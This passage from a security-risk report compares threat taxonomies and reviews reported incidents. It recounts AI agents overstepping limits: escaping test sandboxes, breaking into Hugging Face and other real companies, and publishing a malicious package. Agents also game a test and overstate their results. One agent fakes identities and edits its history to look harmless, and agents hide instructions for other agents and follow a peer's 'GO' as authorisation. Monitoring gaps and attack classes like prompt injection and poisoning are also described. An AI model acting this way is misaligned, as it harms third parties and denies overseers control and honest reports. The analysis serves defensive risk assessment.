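The argument from intent is harder to answer. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July 2026 without knowing which model had attacked it, and reported the matter to the police. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that no malicious human appeared to have initiated the attack, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that "No human directed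 the attack." Neither source is about taxonomies, but the attack they describe is hard to classify using a list made up only of people. "AI agent" would have been the correct label on both dates, and "cybercriminal" on neither. "Unknown" would also have been correct on the first date, but it is much less informative.

An agent built for attack could also keep running after its operator loses control of it, either through a fault in its goals or through sabotage by someone else. The operator's original motive would then be a poor guide to what the agent does next.

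Another reason to keep such cases apart is that their frequency has to be estimated differently. Analysts usually estimate how often criminals will attack from how many there are and what they stand to gain. Neither figure helps with an agent on a test task, where frequency depends on how many tests run, how often the isolation fails and how the model behaves when it does. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which the model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents spread over six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That rate would not carry over to another developer with different safeguards, but it shows the kind of count an estimate would start from.

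### Why others keep actors human

The opposing definitions, which count only people and groups as threat actors, are older and more common. Google Threat Intelligence's *Threat Actor*, for instance, defines threat actors as "known persons or groups responsible for security incidents". Much of the argument for excluding programs depends on the word "responsible". Investigators want to find someone they can arrest, sanction or sue, and none of these measures works on a program. The threat of them won't deter a program either, unless it changes what the operator does.

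Motive also suggests that the threat actors are people. ZeroFox, another security company, describes JADEPUFFER as a probably financially motivated threat actor that "used an autonomous AI agent". It predicts that the next ransomware campaign of this kind will probably come from an unknown or little-regarded group rather than one of the ten best-known operators. A list with a single entry for AI agents could not express this prediction about which people will adopt the technique.

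On this view, AI is a property of the method. Huntress' *What Is an Agentic Threat Actor (ATA)?* uses the new term for a way of operating, so the actor could be an individual, a criminal operation or a more advanced adversary with one or more agents. Its example, however, is JADEPUFFER, which it describes as "an autonomous ransomware agent". WatchGuard also uses that name for an AI system, while ZeroFox uses it for whoever was using one. If a database merges the two entries, readers can't tell whether JADEPUFFER is software or someone the police could look for.

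The case for naming people as the threat actors is strong when they direct the AI agent, but weaker when the agent directs itself. A person or company can still be held answerable for building a self-directed agent, giving it a task and failing to contain it. But they are answerable for carelessness, and have no motive that would help an analyst predict the agent's next target.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) cites the philosopher Sparrow's 2007 argument that lethal autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which no human can justly be held responsible for what the machine did. Sparrow concluded that deploying such weapons is unethical. Someone drawing up a list of threat actors could take the gap as a reason to add the machine, since there would otherwise be nobody to list. But adding it might also widen the gap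 by giving careless developers something else to blame. In *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker*, the law firm Shumaker writes that having an algorithm as the "actor" reopens questions of causation, duty of care and how contracts divide the risk.

A risk register can list an AI agent as the threat and its developer or owner as the party who must fix the problem. The register does not decide legal liability, so worries about blame are easy to overstate.

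### Recording autonomy for any actor

A compromise is to keep the list of actors unchanged and add a field for how much of the attack an AI carried out. The levels Sophos applies to attacks (no AI, AI-generated, AI-augmented and AI-orchestrated) would work with little change. A gang that runs agents would then be recorded as "cybercriminals, AI-orchestrated", which keeps both the motive and the warning about speed. STIX already treats an actor's sophistication and resources as properties that any type of actor can have.

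The field would often be hard to fill in. A victim sees commands and network traffic, and a fast human with good scripts can leave much the same traces as an agent. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wrote in February that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Many entries would have to be "unknown" unless AI developers shared what they could see of how their models were used.

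The field must also be attached to an actor, and a self-directed agent has no malicious party behind it. Naming the developer as an accidental actor suits a case like Anthropic's, in which the isolation failed and the developer can repair it. But the victim may not know who the developer is, and may need to write the scenario before anyone finds out. An "AI agent" type limited to self-directed agents would let the victim write it without identifying the developer.

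## What AI agents have done in recorded cases

Directed, self-directed and hijacked agents have all caused recorded incidents, but the quality of the records varies. Anthropic is the main source on directed agents because it investigates and bans customers who use its Claude models for attacks. Most self-directed cases began as tests of hacking ability in which an agent reached real systems, and the developers and testers involved wrote the accounts. In the one hijacking case, the hijacked agent was a customer-support bot.

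### Attacks that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state, without giving evidence for the attribution. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

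Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The operators stepped in for a few decisions, such as whether to start the actual attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

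Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second. Anthropic can see only the group's use of Claude, so the estimate leaves out any work done with other tools. Claude also overstated its results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

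Claude counts as part of the operators' method under the FAIR guide's rule for the fooled administrator, because they had misled it about the purpose of the work. Claude let the group attack many targets at once with little human labour. The group mostly used standard open-source security software, and its own development work went into connecting that software to Claude.

Guru and colleagues studied a much larger set of attackers: 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to match to ATT&CK techniques, so the sample is not random. It leaves out attackers Anthropic never caught and those it banned without learning much about them.

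Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the actor seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so the result is zero whenever one factor is zero. The researchers added them instead to avoid excluding cases such as an inexperienced user with no clear intent who ends up with a working attack program that can spread by itself. The score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so an analyst can't use it as a probability in a FAIR calculation.

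Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The use of AI to find accounts inside a network the attacker had already entered rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The report interprets this as a move towards the later, more complex stages of an attack. That is plausible, but better detection may have contributed to the rise, as the report notes. Its scoring also gives the most weight to activities such as moving between machines inside a victim's network, so any shift towards them raises the scores automatically.

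Few of the 832 accounts resembled GTG-1002. About 80% used Claude Code, but the most common purpose was writing malware (560 accounts), and only 54 used a model to move through a victim's network. Most used AI to help them prepare, so "cybercriminals" or "script kiddies" would still describe them reasonably well.

Security teams often judge attackers partly by how many techniques they use. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but its technique count was unremarkable. It used 30, compared with a median of 16, and several low-risk accounts used more. A technique count can show that an attacker scanned a network, stole credentials and copied files, but not whether a person or an agent decided what to do after each step, which is what set this campaign apart. The count is also a weak indicator of skill. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled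 about 20, presumably because a model can supply techniques that its user never learned.

The 793 actors analyzed in Verizon's 2026 breach report seldom used AI for little-known malware techniques. This seems more reassuring than the GTG-1002 case but is compatible with it, since that group also relied on familiar tools. Anthropic gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of data and added a twelfth month for its own study, so the two studies are not independent and most of their accounts are probably the same. Both cover only people who used Anthropic's models and were caught, so they don't show what attackers do with other developers' models, or with models that run on attackers' own computers, where no provider can ban them.

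### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. For these tests, they usually turn off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, because the filters would hide that ability.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access. They could install software only through a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out of the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face.

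The problem began two months earlier, during training. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. The agents also discovered they could make the store fetch pages from the internet for them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage in early July and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

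Some agents then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and combined them with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI disclosed in a July update that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

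None of this improved their test scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating. After reading about ExploitGym online, they concluded they would also have to show they had exploited the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for that.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the company's own systems on 19 July, and OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the delay of about a week in detecting the activity as one of the report's main findings. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so this is weaker evidence of how well they would catch a different incident.

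OpenAI had tried to seal the environment, and the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws, so a simple configuration mistake doesn't explain this case. The design of the test also contributed, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that couldn't solve a task rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they kept working.

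### Break-ins from a misconfigured test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and other developers soon reported similar incidents. Many of these came from tests run by Irregular. In those that Anthropic and OpenAI described, a configuration error had left an internet connection open, although according to the prompt there was none.

Anthropic reported three incidents in July, including the break-in at a company that shared its name with the fictional target. Its September follow-up (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth and described the harm in more detail. OpenAI (2026) described one incident in Irregular's tests, and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covers another. The programmer Simon Willison collects such cases on his blog, where *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report that Google's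 Gemini entered three companies' systems in May.

| Model | What it reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | It broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the fictional target's name | It took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package | It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
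| Anthropic's internal research model | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| OpenAI model | A real website with the fictional target's name | It found and used credentials for operating the site |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | An unidentified company's systems | It reportedly altered the company's internal environment |
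| Google's Gemini | Three companies' systems | It got in with guessed or exposed credentials, then stopped when it determined that the companies were real |

Claude Mythos 5 made the most effort. Instructions inside the fictional company told new employees to install a software package that didn't exist. The model worked out that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's computers would install it. Publishing required an account on PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and the account required an email address. The first email providers the model tried required a phone number. After failing to find money for one, it found a provider that didn't require it. Its package was online for about an hour. The security company became a victim only because its scanner automatically installs new packages to check them for malware.

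In most of these cases, the agents used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. The table covers four developers, but every row involves the same testing company, so the cases are less independent than they may appear. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that the Meta case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The cases show that models from several developers will attack real systems when a test is set up this way, but not how often other testing companies make the same mistake.

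### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

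In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to vouch for its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

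Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It hadn't told them what they could and couldn't do there. According to OpenAI, the prompt did list the networks they were allowed to attack and named some systems as off limits. An error in the prompt also led agents in some runs to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the error can't fully explain their behavior.

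AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It restricted internal access to its most capable models and worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block forbidden actions during a run.

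The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models. Developers benefit from a reputation for capable models, but Hugging Face detected and published the attack on its systems before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test, and AISI sells no models. A stunt would also have required the companies to publicise their own failures of supervision.

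### Accidental damage and a hijacked support bot

On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents made its package store unavailable through heavy use, though none of them seems to have been trying to cause damage. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the store so that they could install software. OpenAI took the store offline the next day and revoked the agents' credentials, and cybersecurity tests didn't resume until 7 July.

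The agents had permission to use the store, but by then some had given themselves administrator rights, so the outage was not purely an accident during authorised work. Still, any company whose agents share a service could suffer an overload like this without hacking. In FAIR terms, the method in that case would be a system outage and the intent accidental.

Willison quotes a New York Times report of a milder case, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The main harm from such a mistake is the staff time spent dealing with it.

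The takeover of roughly 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot shows how large the loss from a hijacked agent can be. The size of the loss depends on whether the analyst measures the harm to users, who lost control of their accounts, or to Meta, which had to deal with the consequences of its support system handing them over.

Agents have also tried to hijack other agents. In AISI's tests, the Mythos 5 agent hid instructions where it expected other people's coding assistants to read and follow them, a form of prompt injection. Another agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

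One of OpenAI's agents paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. No outsider was involved, so this was not a hijacking, but the same message from an outsider would have caused the same problem. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, warns that agents that obey such messages and pass them on could spread an attack from one personal assistant to the next.

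### Intent and responsibility

An analyst can infer the intent of GTG-1002 and the Instagram attackers from what people did. Judging the intent of the self-directed agents depends largely on whether they recognised that their targets were real. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents largely to the models' mistaken belief that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

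Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI attack, each time making it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the attack. These copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it in a way that allowed it to continue.

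Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised its target as real. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped by itself, but it continued in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Neither "malicious" nor "accidental" describes it well. Anthropic's models kept to the assigned task, but some of OpenAI's agents drifted from theirs and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Even so, an analyst predicting what a self-directed agent will attack would do better to start with its task and the obstacles to completing it than with the motives listed for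 human actors.

People and organisations are responsible for several of the conditions that made the attacks possible. Irregular's environment was open to the internet, and Anthropic hadn't checked it. OpenAI continued testing after early warnings, and AISI gave its agents internet access without saying how they could use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents as failures of both operational security and the models' behaviour. In July, the company had judged them closer to an operational failure.

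The companies' responses address both problems. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. One is that prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

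### What the counts can't show

Rates calculated from these cases vary enormously. In AISI's tests, 8% of runs included unauthorised action. The six runs that Anthropic reported in July, out of 141,006, give a rate almost 2,000 times lower. The two figures measure different things. AISI gave every agent internet access and a difficult task, and included failed attempts in its count, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, in a much more varied set of tests.

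Anthropic's July figure was also incomplete. The company's search had missed a set of transcripts, so the fourth incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. An incident rate based on that total would mean little, because many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic also simulated the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they don't show how often the models would take such actions in ordinary work, where nobody has asked them to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more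 than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT.

For directed agents, the 832 accounts give a number of attackers but no total number of users or targets, so they can't show how likely a particular company is to face such an attack. An analyst could count the Instagram case as one event with a very large loss or as 20,000 events with small losses, and the two counts would give very different frequencies.

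All these counts omit unreported incidents. Google knew about Gemini's break-ins in July but didn't disclose them until a newspaper asked in September, because it considered them harmless. Victims may not notice an incident either. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the break-in.

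## How frameworks list attacks on machine-learning systems

The FAIR guide names prompt injection, model evasion and training data poisoning, but doesn't explain how they relate to each other or to other attacks on AI systems. Specialist frameworks list many more attacks and sort them in different ways. An analyst who looks up an attack in one of these frameworks needs to know how it sorts them, because the same attack can appear in several places and a familiar name can have a different meaning there.

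### Stage, goal, access and knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report often called AI 100-2, separates attacks on predictive AI, which classifies or scores things as a spam filter does, from attacks on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It sorts the attacks in each group by the stage the attacker interferes with, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's access to and knowledge of the system.

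Attacks on a machine-learning system happen either during training or during use. During training, an attacker can tamper with the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code, and the damage stays in the model for everyone who uses it later. Once the model is in use, an attacker usually works through its inputs and outputs. A company protects training by checking who supplies its data and models, and protects a model in use by controlling its inputs, outputs and permissions.

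Three of the goals resemble the security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability, except that specialists in machine-learning security say "privacy" where most security staff would say "confidentiality". Privacy here includes the model's own secrets, such as its parameters. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system. For example, someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon may not have stolen or broken anything, and the victim may have no connection with the chatbot's owner.

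Who can attack a machine-learning system depends on what access they have. A customer of an online AI service can send it queries. A supplier of ready-made models controls the model, and anyone who can edit a web page that an AI assistant will read controls one of the assistant's resources. An attacker may also control some of the training data or the inputs a model receives in use.

An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to it, since an attacker may know its design in detail but only be able to query it. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, and in a "black-box" attack, they know little or nothing. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test defences against the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, because these attacks need only the access ordinary users have.

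### Where the three attacks fall

Prompt injection targets deployed generative AI systems. In the direct form, the attacker is the system's user and types the malicious instructions. In the indirect form, a third party hides them in something the system will read, and the user is often the victim. The NIST index lists both forms under availability, integrity and privacy, and also lists the direct form under misuse. FAIR has a single entry for prompt injection, which covers both forms and so groups together attackers with quite different access.

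Model evasion is an attack on the integrity of deployed predictive AI. The attacker has to control the input, and in the black-box version also queries the model to find out which changes will fool it.

Data poisoning happens during training, and the attacker needs control of some of the training data. It is an attack on availability if it makes the model generally useless, and an attack on integrity if it makes the model wrong about chosen inputs or plants a backdoor. To use a backdoor, the attacker first poisons the training data and later puts the trigger in an input. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack on predictive AI that requires control of both the training data and the input.

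The categories overlap. The generative half of the index has no entry for evasion, but the chapter on evasion describes a trick that works on chatbots. The attacker draws a forbidden word with typed characters, and the chatbot answers a request it would refuse if the word were written normally. In the generative half, this would count as a jailbreak, an attack that gets around the restrictions on a model's output.

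According to NIST, the index was new in the 2025 edition. It has 23 identifiers for types of attack, but they don't correspond one to one with techniques. Model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model directly, has three identifiers, one each for availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can't choose the labels on the poisoned samples, has one identifier that appears under two goals. NIST has acknowledged an error on the index's first page and plans to correct it in a later revision.

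### Tactics, weaknesses, duties and failures

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) sorts techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that point in an operation. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. For example, fooling an AI malware detector belongs to Defense Evasion, and leaving poisoned training data to keep a foothold belongs to Persistence.

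OWASP organises its lists by weakness, for people who build and test software. One covers applications that use language models and the other covers agents. Because the entries are weaknesses, some don't require an attacker, such as "Misinformation" in the language-model list. Each list has ten entries, and neither covers attacks on image classifiers or other predictive systems.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be protected against some of these attacks. The systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address data poisoning, model poisoning, model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

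The paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection. Instructions that an outsider hides in a job application would probably fall under the general duty, and perhaps also under the wording on inputs designed to make a model err. A direct injection is harder to place, because someone with permission to use the system isn't obviously an "unauthorised third party".

Microsoft classifies failure modes, the ways an agent can go wrong. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* introduced version 2 of the taxonomy in June 2026. Version 1 relied largely on interviews and forecasts, while version 2 draws on a year of attacks by Microsoft's red team, specialists who test systems for weaknesses. It adds seven failure modes, including "session context contamination", in which an attacker plants information early in a long session to skew the agent's later decisions.

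The red team got in most reliably through cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. This supports FAIR's choice to list prompt injection as an initial attack method. It doesn't help much with estimating frequency, because the attackers were testers and Microsoft describes how often they succeeded only in phrases such as "very high frequency".

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the networking company Cisco, starts with 19 attacker objectives and divides them into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It includes harmful content, such as hate speech, because attackers may use prompt injection to produce it. The report also compares frameworks on seven dimensions chosen by Cisco, giving its own framework a "yes" on all seven and each named rival a "yes" on only one. At least one rating, the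 "no" ATLAS got for coverage of multiple agents and tools, now looks dated, because the current release of ATLAS labels techniques that apply to agentic AI and includes a warning that agents are valuable targets.

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced the second version of the company's framework nine months after the first. Cisco had found that researchers disagreed about whether difficult cases were prompt injections or jailbreaks, so it merged the two objectives. It reassigned the jailbreak identifier, OB-002, to "Agentic Autonomy Failures", in which an agent departs from its task without any identifiable outside instruction.

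The new objective gives self-directed agents their own category. Cisco uses it for a coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 after people had repeatedly told it to change nothing, and for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### The three attacks across the frameworks

| Framework | Prompt injection | Model evasion | Training data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR taxonomy (2025) | Prompt injection; no identifier | Model evasion; no identifier | Training data poisoning; no identifier |
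| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Prompt Injection, NISTAML.018; Indirect Prompt Injection, NISTAML.015 | Evasion, NISTAML.022; Black-box Evasion, NISTAML.025 | Data Poisoning, NISTAML.013; special forms at .012, .021, .023 and .024 |
| MITRE ATLAS (July 2026) | LLM Prompt Injection, AML.T0051 | Evade AI Model, AML.T0015 | Poison Training Data, AML.T0020 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) | Prompt Injection, LLM01:2025 | No entry | Data and Model Poisoning, LLM04:2025 |
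| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026) | Closest entry: Agent Goal Hijack, ASI01 | No entry | No entry; Memory & Context Poisoning, ASI06, is a different attack |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Not named | Adversarial examples or model evasion | Data poisoning |
| Microsoft, version 2 (June 2026) | Cross-domain prompt injection; no identifier | Not named in the update | Not named in the update; memory poisoning is a different attack |
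| Cisco, version 1 (December 2025) | Direct Prompt Injection, AITech-1.1; Indirect Prompt Injection, AITech-1.2 | Adversarial Evasion, OB-011 | Training Data Poisoning, AITech-6.1 |

Entries in the same column aren't always equivalent. Cisco's "Adversarial Evasion" includes "Defense-Aware Payloads" and "Conditional Attack Execution". Judging by their names, these involve malicious content that behaves differently depending on where it runs, whereas evasion in the NIST report usually means something like altering an image to fool a classifier. Memory poisoning also differs from training data poisoning, because it changes what an agent has stored without changing the model's parameters.

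Identifiers can also change meaning. AITech-2.1 is "Jailbreak" in the first version of Cisco's framework and "Excessive Agency" in the second. A company comparing incident records from before and after the change could mistake jailbreaks for agents exceeding their authority. Even within the 2025 report, AITech-1.3 refers to multi-agent prompt injection in the main text and goal manipulation in the appendix. Analysts should record the name and version along with the number.

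### What FAIR's three entries leave out

FAIR's three entries mostly describe ways to make a model behave wrongly. Prompt injection can also expose private data, but none of the three covers attacks that extract secrets from a model's ordinary answers.

In model theft, which the NIST index calls Model Extraction (NISTAML.031), the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its design or build a copy that performs about as well. The copy may be valuable in itself, and it also helps with further attacks because the attacker can study it closely and use white-box methods against the original. In training data extraction, the attacker gets a model to reproduce text it was trained on, which may include email addresses and phone numbers. The NIST index lists this under Data Extraction (NISTAML.038), and Cisco's first version lists it as Training Data Exposure (AISubtech-8.2.1).

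Attackers can target an agent's tools and memory. An agent reads a description of each tool to decide when and how to use it, and an attacker can poison a tool by putting instructions in that description. The first version of Cisco's framework lists this as Tool Poisoning (AISubtech-12.1.2). Microsoft reports that it moved from a theoretical risk to a real one as more developers adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Attackers can also poison the memory of agents that save notes between sessions. According to Microsoft, a single successful injection can plant a false memory that the agent carries into later sessions.

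The rest of the FAIR taxonomy covers some of these attacks. A poisoned tool from an outside supplier fits under supply chain attacks, one of the sixteen initial attack methods. Poisoned memory often starts with prompt injection, so that entry would be correct, but it doesn't show that the attack can outlast the message that started it. An analyst can classify the theft of a model or its training data as data exfiltration, but if the thief does it by opening a customer account and querying the model, none of the sixteen initial methods describes how the attack began.

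Longer lists also have gaps. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes access controls for agents, compares a set of documented attacks on agents with the OWASP, ATLAS and Cisco taxonomies. It finds that none of them has a category for tampering with records or denying one's actions. This slightly overstates the gap, because Cisco's separate list of supply chain threats includes "telemetry or forensics tampering". The gap is still significant, because an agent in AISI's tests edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

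A short list is reasonable in a guide for risk registers, because few companies could estimate a separate frequency for each of Cisco's 112 subtechniques. Those that need more detail can extend the FAIR list.

Analysts may treat the list as a checklist and never write a scenario for an attack that isn't on it. For a company whose most valuable asset is a model, the missing scenario could be the one with the largest loss. The problem is the selection of attacks rather than the length of the list, and one more entry, for extracting a model or its data through queries, would fill the most important gap.

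### Why a list of techniques is not a list of risks

A technique supplies only the method in a risk scenario. Prompt injection has the same identifier whether the target is a museum chatbot that can only answer questions about opening hours or a finance department's assistant that can issue payments. The museum might have to apologise for a rude answer, while the finance department could lose a great deal of money. Once the scenario is complete, the security team can still use the identifier to look up known examples and defences.

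Many techniques cause no loss by themselves. For example, AML.T0000.000 in ATLAS covers attackers searching journals and conference papers, which a company wouldn't list in its risk register. ATLAS also labels techniques by maturity. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. An analyst could use these labels to decide which scenarios to write first, but they don't indicate how often attacks happen, since a single incident is enough for "Realized".

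A single loss can also involve several techniques. An attacker might use an indirect injection to plant a false memory, which might later lead the agent to send out confidential files. A register with one row for each technique would count this loss three times.

Losses without an attacker may not be counted. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking. A register based only on their index would have no row for an agent that deletes a database by mistake.

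Most of these frameworks don't claim to measure risk. Vassilev and colleagues write that their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions in light of the attacks. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) likewise classes ATLAS as a knowledge base, unlike Microsoft's separate method for scoring AI security risks. The frameworks are also hard to apply to insurance, because they list attack techniques, whereas policies pay for losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares the main threat catalogues with what named insurance products cover, exclude or don't mention, and describes itself as the first known study to do so in comparable detail.

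In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) criticises ATLAS and the OWASP list for language models as "static catalogs" that don't connect attacks to business losses. His alternative has nine domains, each linked to types of loss such as legal costs or damage to reputation. His example of a scenario built from a domain is "External actor uses prompt injection via API", where the API is the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. This scenario is incomplete by FAIR's standard because it doesn't specify an asset or effect.

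Huwyler also sorted 133 incidents that a public database recorded between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chain problems for seven. The other six domains, which include poisoning and evasion, accounted for nine combined. The 81 misuse incidents include more than prompt injections, because Huwyler's misuse domain also covers deepfakes and disinformation. The nine incidents don't show that poisoning is rare, because a victim may never discover it. The FAIR list gives each of the three attacks one line, but nothing in these figures suggests that they are equally common.

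## Prompt injection

Prompt injection takes less preparation than the other two attacks. The attacker only needs a way to get text into a language model's input, and doesn't need a copy of the model or access to its training data.

### Instructions and data in one stream

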